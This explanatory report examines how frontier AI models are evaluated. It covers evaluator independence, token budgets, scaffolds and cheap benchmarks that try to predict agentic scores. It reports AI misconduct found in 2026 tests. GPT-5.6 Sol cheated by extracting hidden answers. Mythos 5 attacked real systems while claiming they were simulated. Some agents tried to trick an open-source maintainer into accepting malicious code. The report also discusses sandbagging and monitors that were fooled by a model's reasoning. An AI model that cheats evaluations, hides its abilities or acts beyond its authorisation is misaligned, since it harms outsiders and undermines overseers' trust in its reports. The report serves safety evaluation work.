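| METR | Nonprofit that takes no payment from developers for evaluations | Separate agreement with each developer | METR, under terms that vary |
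| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | Voluntary cooperation by developers | The institute |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Part of the Commerce Department | Voluntary agreements | The center, for some tests |
| Irregular | Private security company | Contracts with developers | Often the developer |

AI developers hire Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, to test their models' hacking abilities. The results often appear in the developer's safety report, as they did in OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5. A contractor can work closely with the people who built a model, but it depends on the developer for business, and readers see mainly the results that the developer includes.

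The two government bodies don't depend on developers for money, and they can bring in expertise from national security agencies. AISI already works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. But the arrangements they have relied on are voluntary, so neither could force a developer to hand over an unreleased model. They don't need permission to test open models. In 2025, for instance, the American center published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones.

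METR has also tested models without the developer's involvement. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 12 of its 15 model reports as partnerships with developers. The other three, on models from DeepSeek and the Chinese model family Qwen, involved no company. METR takes no payment for this work, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free tokens. Its money comes from donors, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*.

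Evaluators can have little time with a model, even when they partner with its developer. METR first received a version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 4, 2025. On November 12, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft of its report two days later.

OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve that report and the later one on GPT-5.6 Sol. In both, METR said that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. They informally agreed that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions after the review. METR also cautioned that its evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight", which is fair given OpenAI's legal power to block those conclusions.

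For Claude Opus 5.5, METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR had more independence with the Frontier Risk Report. None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report, although each could remove non-public information about itself. METR promised to mention a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

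Each company could also withdraw before it approved the use of its information, without METR telling the public, so readers could not know whether a fifth company had taken part and left. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, partly to protect its working relationships. One commenter on the report concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does.

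METR has nevertheless criticised its partners in public. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automated research. That doesn't mean METR thought the risk was high. The criticism evidently did not end the relationship, since Anthropic let METR in for the 11-week investigation three months later.

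METR got that deeper access on the condition that Anthropic could remove non-public information from the November report. METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that METR had complete independence to form its conclusions, but that publishing the causes of the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and help other companies go faster.

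His second reason is plausible, because a list of the methods that accelerate AI research would help anyone trying to do the same. But outsiders have to take much of METR's analysis on trust, especially its estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. A second evaluator with the same access could check that estimate without making the details public.

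## When is an agentic score too low, too high or unsafe to obtain?

An agentic score is too low when something about the test stops a capable agent from succeeding, and too high when the agent gets credit for work it didn't do. Evaluators also ran into a more serious problem in 2026, when agents they were testing attacked real people and organisations.

### One million tokens or ten

Most agentic tests limit how many tokens a model can use. An agent that reaches the limit fails, even if it was close to finishing. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI-led study of 12 models and seven benchmarks, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much such limits lower scores. They ran six models ten times on each task in five of the benchmarks and used existing AISI results for the other two, a set of 71 hacking tasks and a simulated corporate network called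 The Last Ones.

AISI's blog post on the work, *More compute, more capability*, reports that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, a budget of up to five million tokens improved performance by about 22%.

AISI doesn't say whether these are relative gains or percentage points. A rise from 40% to 50%, for example, is a gain of 10 percentage points but a relative gain of 25%. The detailed results suggest that AISI means relative gains. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models gained only 11.9 points on average between 64,000 and five million tokens, so they can't have gained 22 points on average over part of that range. If the 25% is relative too, the average score on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, rose from about 53% to 66%, or 13 points.

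McFadyen and colleagues mainly compared their large budgets with the budgets that other evaluators typically use:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line jobs) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
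| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The software gains look tiny here because the comparison starts from budgets that are already large. On TerminalBench, a limit of seven million tokens lowers the score only a little, but a limit of one million lowers it a lot. On HealthBench, even a small budget was enough. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

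Hacking is one area where agents can do better with more tokens. About six of AISI's 71 hacking tasks (8%) needed at least ten million tokens before any model solved them. All ten models that attempted the set were still improving at the limit of 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

### Why do long tasks suffer most?

AISI also looked at 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks, and found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. The relationship is a power law:

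> tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)ᵏ

Here c is a constant and k is between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens if k is 1, and about five times as many if k is 0.7. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these matter most for judging whether an agent could carry out a large project alone.

AISI gives the example of an agent using thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week's work. Token use therefore rises about a millionfold from a minute's work to a week's, much more than the formula implies. A 40-hour week has 2,400 minutes, so even with k = 1 a week's work should use only about 2,400 times as many tokens as a minute's. AISI has not yet published the full analysis, and tasks vary widely, so the formula is better for explaining why budgets matter than for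 choosing one.

The token budget has a large effect on time horizons. AISI estimates that the best models have an 80% time horizon on its hacking tasks of roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the set took people about 12 hours when AISI described the set in May.

Progress also looks faster with a larger budget, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend in horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one.

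The right token budget depends on the threat model. A wealthy criminal group or a government could pay for hundreds of millions of tokens, while a teenager probably could not, although prices keep falling. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing scores across a range of budgets, which would cover both cases. Few publications come close to this, and 42 of the 61 sources that report results on the seven benchmarks give no token limit.

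Evaluators can't raise token budgets forever. In earlier work with the security company Irregular, AISI found that the cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises because the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI now plans to look for a minimum informative budget, the point at which more tokens no longer help a model solve harder tasks.

### One chance to answer

The scaffold can limit an agent's score even when the agent has plenty of tokens. Many tests accept only one submission. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeatedly and gave credit if any answer was right. Compared with the first submission alone, this raised scores by 10.4 points on TerminalBench, 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam.

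Some of that gain depends on help that a real user might not have. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback from the scaffold on whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 without it. A hacker gets this feedback from the attack itself, which either works or fails, but someone following a model's advice on growing a virus may wait weeks to find out whether it worked. Giving credit if any submission is correct is therefore reasonable for a hacking test but too generous for many biology questions.

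The study used one simple, general-purpose scaffold, so a team that builds software for one kind of attack could probably get better performance from the same model, though nobody knows how much better. Evaluators should therefore treat a low agentic score as a lower bound unless they have tried several scaffolds.

Refusals can also hide what a model can do, as they did on ABC-Bench's screening task. Developers can solve this by giving evaluators a version with fewer safeguards. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR both the final model and a version that METR calls "railfree". AISI runs its hacking tests with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off. But removing safeguards also leaves less protection if the agent does something the evaluators didn't plan for.

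### Could a model fail on purpose?

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It could have a reason to if it recognised that a high score would lead its developer to restrict or retrain it. More tokens and better tools wouldn't raise its score, since the model would waste them.

Sandbagging is hard to detect because a model that hides a skill and a model that lacks it both fail the task. An unexpected failure is weak evidence of sandbagging by itself. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set, and there are many innocent explanations for that. In late 2025 AISI published an auditing game that compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which suggests that evaluators have no standard check for it.

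There is much more evidence of agents cheating to succeed than of agents failing on purpose. In the 2026 cases described below, agents broke rules to complete their tasks, and no evaluator reported that a model had deliberately failed. This doesn't rule out sandbagging, because a model that did it well would leave little evidence. But for anyone interpreting a score today, the known cases make cheating the more pressing problem.

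### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours, 71 hours or 270

METR counts an agent as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests would check.

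METR then had to decide what to do with those attempts. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at some long tasks, solves two honestly, fails four and cheats on the other four. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if the evaluator drops those attempts, and 60% if cheating counts as success. METR faced the same choice, and its estimates of the 50% time horizon were even further apart:

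| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 2 of 10 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 2 of 6 | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | 6 of 10 | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's usual method gives 11.3 hours. That figure could be too low, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. It could also be too high, because METR can only mark down the cheating it detects.

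Dropping the attempts removes too much of the evidence. It left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The upper end of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

The 270-hour figure gives the model credit for projects it didn't complete. It is also far outside the range METR can measure, since none of METR's tasks takes a person longer than 30 hours. Finding holes in a test takes some skill, and that skill is relevant to a threat model about hacking, but it doesn't show that the agent could build the software METR asked for.

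METR considered none of the three numbers robust, so it relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI. It used these to rule out fully automated AI research and to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research, and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

The conclusion may well be right, but this evidence is weaker than a successful test would have been. The benchmark scores came from the company whose model METR was judging. A trend can also only indicate what a typical new model should be able to do, so it can miss the unusual models that a pre-release test is supposed to catch.

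Sol is an extreme case of a common problem. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. METR believes the wording of the scaffold's prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so part of the problem may be fixable. Evaluators also need to review what the agents did, either themselves or with software, before they publish a score.

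### What does a model do when it suspects a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can come from details such as an artificial company name, a network with no ordinary users or a task that looks like a well-known puzzle. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment and found that it had substantial awareness of its situation. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment that ran the open-source agent OpenClaw in an isolated environment. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the agent's human operators and worked out a timeline of some of AISI's research.

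This awareness can lower or raise a capability score. A model might hide what it can do to avoid restrictions, which lowers the score. A model that treats the targets as fictional might attack them without the restraint it would show towards a real hospital or bank, which raises the score compared with its behaviour outside the test. It might also look for the grading program, since tests usually have one.

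Tests of a model's behaviour are even more vulnerable. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misconduct was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A clean record could therefore mean either that a model behaves better or that it is better at recognising when it is being watched.

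Evaluators can't settle this from the model's stated beliefs, as Anthropic learned from a hacking test of Claude Mythos 5. According to the test's instructions, the model had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected. While it attacked real systems, the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything was simulated. Anthropic at first accepted this explanation but withdrew it after a longer investigation.

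The investigators restarted the model from points in the recorded run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. When the investigators showed individual pieces of the original evidence to copies of the model without the preceding history, those copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue the task.

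Anthropic then simulated the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The drop is encouraging, but Anthropic is cautious about whether it would carry over to real systems. The same uncertainty applies to AISI's simulated attacks with GPT-6 Astra.

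### Ten runs out of 122

Between July 25 and 28, 2026, AISI compared an existing cyber range with a new one in 122 runs across seven models. On July 28 its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet aimed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert.

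In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project by deceiving one of its maintainers. A human reviewer caught the code and refused to approve it. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on people being alert.

Both of Sol's actions took place in one run. The other nine runs with such actions were Mythos 5's, about one in five of the 43 it made. That rate is not a reliable estimate of how often the model behaves this way, because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and some later agents found and reused what earlier ones had left behind.

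The agents did not break out of AISI's isolated environment. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. But the faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

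Other organisations had similar failures. OpenAI's models had escaped an internal test earlier in July and broken into Hugging Face's systems. CyberScoop reports another incident on July 29, during a hacking test that Irregular ran on an OpenAI model. According to Business Standard, Irregular meant to keep the test offline, but a configuration error connected it to the internet. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into that site. Irregular found no impact beyond the site's own data and paused the evaluations.

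Anthropic has disclosed four incidents, including the one with Mythos 5, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four occurred in tests from the same outside partner, and in each case the model was online by mistake. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of test runs and missed one incident from January. It later searched 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. Anthropic admits that its checks before release had not shown that its models might behave this badly.

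### What does a safer test give up?

When AISI published the incident report in August, it said staff would have to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. It was adding detailed network controls to its cyber ranges, and monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a run. It also planned to check that agents can solve each task by the intended route, and was auditing past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed. On October 1, AISI posted an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

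Cutting internet access makes a test safer but less like a real attack. Attackers can search for known weaknesses, download new tools and contact their victims. An agent without a connection may fail only because it lacks one program, and evaluators may then underestimate its abilities. They can avoid part of this problem with more detailed controls, such as letting the agent download approved tools but blocking it from sending messages or publishing anything.

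Such a test still can't show whether an agent could deceive a real person. The July runs provided some evidence of this, but only by exposing people who hadn't agreed to take part. Testers could use simulated victims instead, but a model may recognise that they are simulated.

Isolation also has to work. The tests by Irregular and by Anthropic's partner were supposed to be offline, so a rule against internet access would not have prevented those incidents. Live monitoring is therefore especially valuable. Anthropic reports that its new monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it also treated the model's claims about a simulation as true.

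Larger token budgets make monitoring even more important. An agent with 100 million tokens can show abilities that it would not show with a smaller budget, but it also has many more chances to do something harmful. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, too long for one person to watch.

Evaluators may not be able to make all these choices themselves. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI is reviewing its procedures for outside testing, including how it assesses requests to give its models internet access. That is a sensible precaution after the summer's incidents, but it also gives a developer more influence over how realistic an independent test of its model can be.

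### Leaked questions and leaky networks

Knowledge benchmarks have simpler versions of some of these faults. Refusals can lower their scores, as happened with Claude Opus 4 on the Human Pathogen questions, and so can faulty grading, as happened with the dollar sign in Reflection's instructions. Budgets can also affect scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, which uses no tools, the models gained almost 12 points from a much larger budget and repeated answers.

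In knowledge benchmarks, the closest equivalent to cheating is a question that leaked into the model's training data. Agentic tests have this problem too. McFadyen and colleagues warn that newer models may have trained on some of the public FrontierMath problems. But a leaked question is often harder to detect than an agent's cheating, because a multiple-choice answer looks the same whether the model remembered it or worked it out. An agent that steals the answer during a test has to take actions to do so, and the record contains those actions, though searching it takes time and tools.

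Evaluators can keep benchmark questions private or replace them if they leak. Writing new questions is expensive (WMDP cost $200,000), but they work for any model until they leak too. An agentic test, however, needs continual maintenance, because a stronger agent may find a weakness in the environment that every earlier agent missed. A leaked question can also make a score misleading, but a multiple-choice test without tools gives the model no way to attack anyone.

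## If the two kinds of score rise together, why run both?

Agentic tests are expensive and need constant maintenance, and in 2026 several of them led to attacks on outsiders. They would be hard to justify if they only confirmed what cheaper tests had already shown. That could happen if one general ability drove all scores, because the models that answered the most questions correctly would then also complete the most tasks.

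Agentic benchmarks cost much more to run than non-agentic ones. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) estimates that running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one bug-fixing task from the agentic benchmark SWE-bench Verified costs about $1.19, or roughly $600 for all 500 tasks. A typical item from a non-agentic benchmark costs about a cent.

### One ranking for almost everything

Rank correlation measures how similarly two tests order the same models. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks from a set of 17 and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. When it sorted the benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. The 0.68 figure should be much lower if maths and coding tests measured separate abilities.

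Hazardous knowledge seems to follow the same pattern. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that WMDP scores correlated 81% to 88% with general capability, depending on the field. The paper warns of the "jangle fallacy", the mistake of thinking two things differ because they have different names. Evaluators who report hazardous knowledge and autonomy as separate quantities might be making this mistake.

There is also direct evidence about agents. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) used simple benchmarks to accurately predict how well GPT-4 and Claude 2 would do on two collections of agentic tasks, even though its formula had been fitted only to much weaker models. The method first condenses the simple scores into three underlying abilities (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026). More recently, *Predicting Time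 Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* found that a general index built from many benchmarks accounted for more than 99% of the variation, on a logarithmic scale, in METR's 50% time horizons.

### Predicting an agent's score from 100 short items

PACE is the most detailed attempt to replace agentic tests with cheaper ones. Song and colleagues used 14 models, 19 non-agentic benchmarks with more than 44,000 items in total, and four agentic benchmarks. Their method has four steps:

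1. Set one model aside.
2. Use the other 13 to choose 100 non-agentic items. Some are items on which the models' results best match their ranking on the agentic benchmark. Others must also reflect the main patterns across the whole pool of items.
3. Fit a formula that turns a model's results on those items into an agentic score.
4. Predict the score of the model set aside, then repeat the process for each of the 14.

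The formula is a weighted sum:

> predicted agentic score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀

Here x₁ is the model's result on the first item and w₁ is the weight the formula gives to that item.

| Agentic benchmark | Average error | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (web research) | 5.8 points | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 2.1 points | 0.67 | 79% |
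| SWE-bench Multimodal (fixing bugs, with images) | 2.2 points | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench (writing tests that expose bugs) | 5.1 points | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 points | 0.81 | 84% |

This is impressive for a test that costs about a dollar, but the small errors are less informative than they look. SWE-bench Verified has the smallest error but also the weakest ranking, probably because the 14 models scored so close together that even a poor prediction was close to the actual score. Song and colleagues also tried Lasso, a standard statistical method, on the same benchmark. It could barely rank the models, with a rank correlation of 0.15, yet its average error was only 2.8 points.

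With so few models and so many items, some items will match the agentic ranking by luck. Suppose 6 of the 13 models solve an item that has nothing to do with agentic skill. There are 1,716 ways to pick 6 models out of 13, so the chance that the solvers are exactly the six best agents is 1 in 1,716. If a tenth of the 44,000 items were like this, about two or three would match the ranking perfectly, and many more would come close.

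Leaving a model out of the fit and then predicting its score is a good check for overfitting. Lasso matched the GAIA scores of the models it was fitted to within 0.02 points but missed the others by 8.6. PACE's error rose only from 4.6 to 5.8 points, so its items evidently carry some information about new models.

It is less clear what that information is. SWE-bench Verified involves only text, but 63 of the 100 items chosen to predict it are visual puzzles or questions about images of web pages. Song and colleagues explain that these items separate the strongest models most sharply. The items may therefore predict the score because they identify which current models are best overall, not because fixing bugs requires the same skills. The formula could greatly overestimate the score of a future model with excellent vision and mediocre coding. Song and colleagues acknowledge that it depends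 on new models resembling the 14 they used.

PACE also doesn't show that knowledge predicts autonomy, because its pool includes tests of coding, debugging, planning and tool use. For SWT-Bench, 56 of the 100 items came from a planning benchmark and 34 from the web-page questions. In the 2024 work on GPT-4 and Claude 2, the predictions likewise relied heavily on a programming test.

*AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark of the visual skills that agents need, suggests that a set of questions can stand in for some agentic tests if it covers the same skill. On its spatial-planning questions, 12 models ranked in much the same order as on an interactive test in the same area, with a correlation of 0.895. The benchmark's model rankings had a correlation of only 0.59 with those on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A virology quiz does not cover the skills used in hacking, so this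 result does not support using one in place of a hacking test.

### Is there anything besides general ability?

Principal component analysis can check whether one ability explains all the scores. It treats each model as a point on a chart with one axis for each benchmark. The first component is the direction in which the points differ most. The second is the direction in which they differ most among those at right angles to the first. If general ability were the only thing affecting the scores, all later components would look like random noise.

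Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first principal component of models' benchmark scores accounted for about half of the variation. Every benchmark that contributed much to this component had a positive weight. GPQA Diamond had the largest weight, so a model's results on science questions are a good guide to its general capability.

The second component gave these weights to the benchmarks that mattered most:

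| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work by an agent | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Playing a factory-building game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Visual prediction | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

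A model scores high on this component if it is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and mathematics, than its overall ability would suggest. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's. The five lowest were all OpenAI's.

This is weak evidence for a separate agentic ability. Epoch AI compared the component with those found in random data of the same shape and judged its significance borderline. Many models also lacked scores on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models, which could hide or distort real differences.

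The component fits Anthropic's focus on agentic coding, and Epoch AI uses it to discuss why scores rise together. A single deep ability may make models better at everything, or developers may be working separately on many abilities at once because customers want all of them. Past scores would look much the same in both cases, but only a deep ability would guarantee that the correlation continues.

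An unlearning method developed by Li and colleagues removed most of a small model's hazardous biology knowledge but little of its general knowledge. A developer could do something similar to a capable agent, or train a model heavily on hacking without teaching it any biology. Evaluators who still expected the two kinds of score to rise together would then misjudge the model.

### Six models and three years

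A high correlation between two tests can also come from comparing old models with new ones. These six models are invented:

| Model | Year | Knowledge score | Agentic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 25% | 2% |
| B | 2024 | 35% | 8% |
| C | 2025 | 48% | 20% |
| D | 2026 | 70% | 62% |
| E | 2026 | 73% | 55% |
| F | 2026 | 76% | 47% |

The rank correlation is

> 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

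where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Model D ranks third on knowledge and first on the agentic test, so d = 2. For F, the ranks are first and third, so d is again 2 in size. The other four have the same rank on both tests. The result is 1 − (6 × 8) / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.77, slightly above Epoch AI's median. But among the three models from 2026 the correlation is −1, because the one that knows the most is the worst agent. An evaluator in 2026 has to judge D, E and F, and their knowledge scores would be misleading.

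Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own figures and names METR's time horizon as a benchmark on which current models differ. The time-horizon data cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.5 would score higher than GPT-2 XL on almost any test.

Some of the correlation comes from release dates. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) estimated the steady improvement over time on five benchmarks and removed it from the scores of 19 models. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the share of variation explained by the first component fell from 90% to 77%. Most of the shared pattern remained, which supports the objection to running both kinds of test. However, all five benchmarks consist of questions or short coding problems, so the result doesn't show whether agentic scores would still correlate with knowledge scores after the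 same adjustment.

METR has found some clear differences between models of the same period. As tdko noted in *tdko's Shortform*, METR measured a 50% horizon of 39 minutes for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with about 90 minutes for o3 and about 80 for Claude Opus 4.

A later forecast also misjudged the order of some top models. Aigazine reported that Epoch AI had used its general index to predict METR horizons for three models. The formula behind the forecast accounted for 92% of the variation in METR's earlier results. METR's own readings in March 2026 put Gemini 3 Pro, the predicted leader, in last place:

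| Model | Horizon predicted from the index | METR's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.9 hours | About 3.7 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 hours | About 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 hours | About 4.9 hours |

Some of the mismatch could be noise in METR's measurements. The revised tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) also shifted some estimates substantially, and a substitute can't be expected to agree with an agentic test more closely than two versions of that test agree with each other. Three models are also too few to prove much. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) describes two agent-safety benchmarks that seemed to rank seven models in roughly opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. The same caution applies to Epoch AI's correlations, some of which may rest on as few as five shared models.

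### The right order and the wrong side of the line

A developer that promises stronger safeguards above a threshold needs to know whether its model has crossed it. Even a perfect ranking wouldn't show this, because a model ranked second out of 14 could be above or below the threshold.

Predicted scores can help, but not near a policy's threshold. Suppose a policy requires stronger safeguards once a model scores 50% on some agentic test, and an evaluator predicts that score with a formula as accurate as PACE. If the formula's errors follow a bell curve, its average error of 3.8 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.8 points. The table gives the chance that the model's true score is 50% or more, both for that error and for PACE's larger error on GAIA.

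| Predicted score | Average error of 3.8 points | Average error of 5.8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 47% | 26% | 34% |
| 45% | 15% | 24% |
| 40% | 2% | 8% |
| 30% | Under 0.1% | 0.3% |

A prediction of 30% would be quite reassuring, but a prediction of 47% would be inconclusive. These figures probably understate the real risk, because a formula based on past models is most likely to fail on an unusual model.

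All these results also concern ordinary benchmarks. PACE predicts scores on web research and software tasks. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* reports that the pool behind its general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to compare models on hacking.

Hacking tests can reveal large gaps between current models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses about 15 cyber benchmarks to estimate that the released version of Claude Mythos Preview is seven months ahead of the trend (uncertainty range 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Many of the benchmarks first used to compare the two models hid this difference because they were nearly saturated. On one test of complete attacks, built by Irregular, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs, Claude Opus 4.8 in 16.6% and Gemini 3 Pro in none.

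A predicted score also comes without a record of what the agent did. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) points out that agents can fail different tasks in one benchmark for different reasons, which an overall success rate hides. An evaluator can see from the record of a real run whether the agent lacked a skill, ran out of tokens or cheated. METR found out how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, and AISI found GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks, only by running the agents.

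### What would make an agentic test redundant?

An agentic test of dangerous capability would be redundant if evaluators could predict its result from cheaper scores well enough to make the same decisions about safeguards. To show this, researchers would need to:

- predict the result of a dangerous-capability test, such as an attack on a cyber range, instead of an ordinary benchmark
- fix the formula before the new models come out
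- compare models released at about the same time, including some whose developers trained them in unusual ways
- count how often the prediction falls on the wrong side of the threshold, especially when it wrongly clears a model

None of the studies above does all of this, and doing it would take many models. If the formula wrongly clears 5% of the models that cross the threshold, the chance that it catches n of them in a row is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. Researchers would therefore need 59 dangerous models without a single miss to be reasonably confident that the miss rate is under 5%, and PACE used only 14 models in total.

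### Cheap tests first

Song and colleagues suggest using PACE as a first screen and running full agentic tests only on models that look competitive. For dangerous capabilities, the natural equivalent is to run the full test on any model whose predicted score is near or above the threshold. If the threshold is 50%, the table above suggests running it when the prediction is about 35% or 40% or higher, because wrongly clearing a dangerous model is much worse than wasting a few hundred dollars on an unnecessary test.

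Suppose a developer saves 40 versions of a model during training. Running full agentic tests on all of them, at $600 each, would cost $24,000. Screening all 40 for a dollar each and fully testing only the five closest to the threshold would cost about $3,040. The savings would be much larger for tests with budgets of 100 million tokens. Fewer agentic runs would also give agents fewer chances to attack someone.

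The screen should include questions on planning, coding and tool use as well as hazardous knowledge. It also needs private or regularly replaced questions, since a developer who knew the 100 questions could train on them and change the prediction without changing what the agent can do. Evaluators should fully test a random sample of the models that the screen clears, and refit the formula if its predictions become less accurate.

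Screening makes the most sense for intermediate versions and for the many small open models that nobody would otherwise test. Evaluators should run the agentic tests on a new flagship model whatever the screening result, because it is more likely than any other to be unlike the models already tested, and the few thousand dollars the tests cost is a trivial part of its development budget.

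## How do developers and governments weigh the two kinds of evidence today?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all test their models in several ways, but none sets safeguards automatically based on a test score. Each company describes its capability thresholds in words, and its own staff judge whether a model has crossed one. Laws in the European Union and California require large developers to assess dangerous capabilities but mostly let them choose the tests. The amount of computation used in training is the only measurement of a model that triggers legal duties by itself.

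### Thresholds in words

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's entries for biology and AI research follow the April 2025 version.

| Developer | Biology and chemistry | Hacking | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
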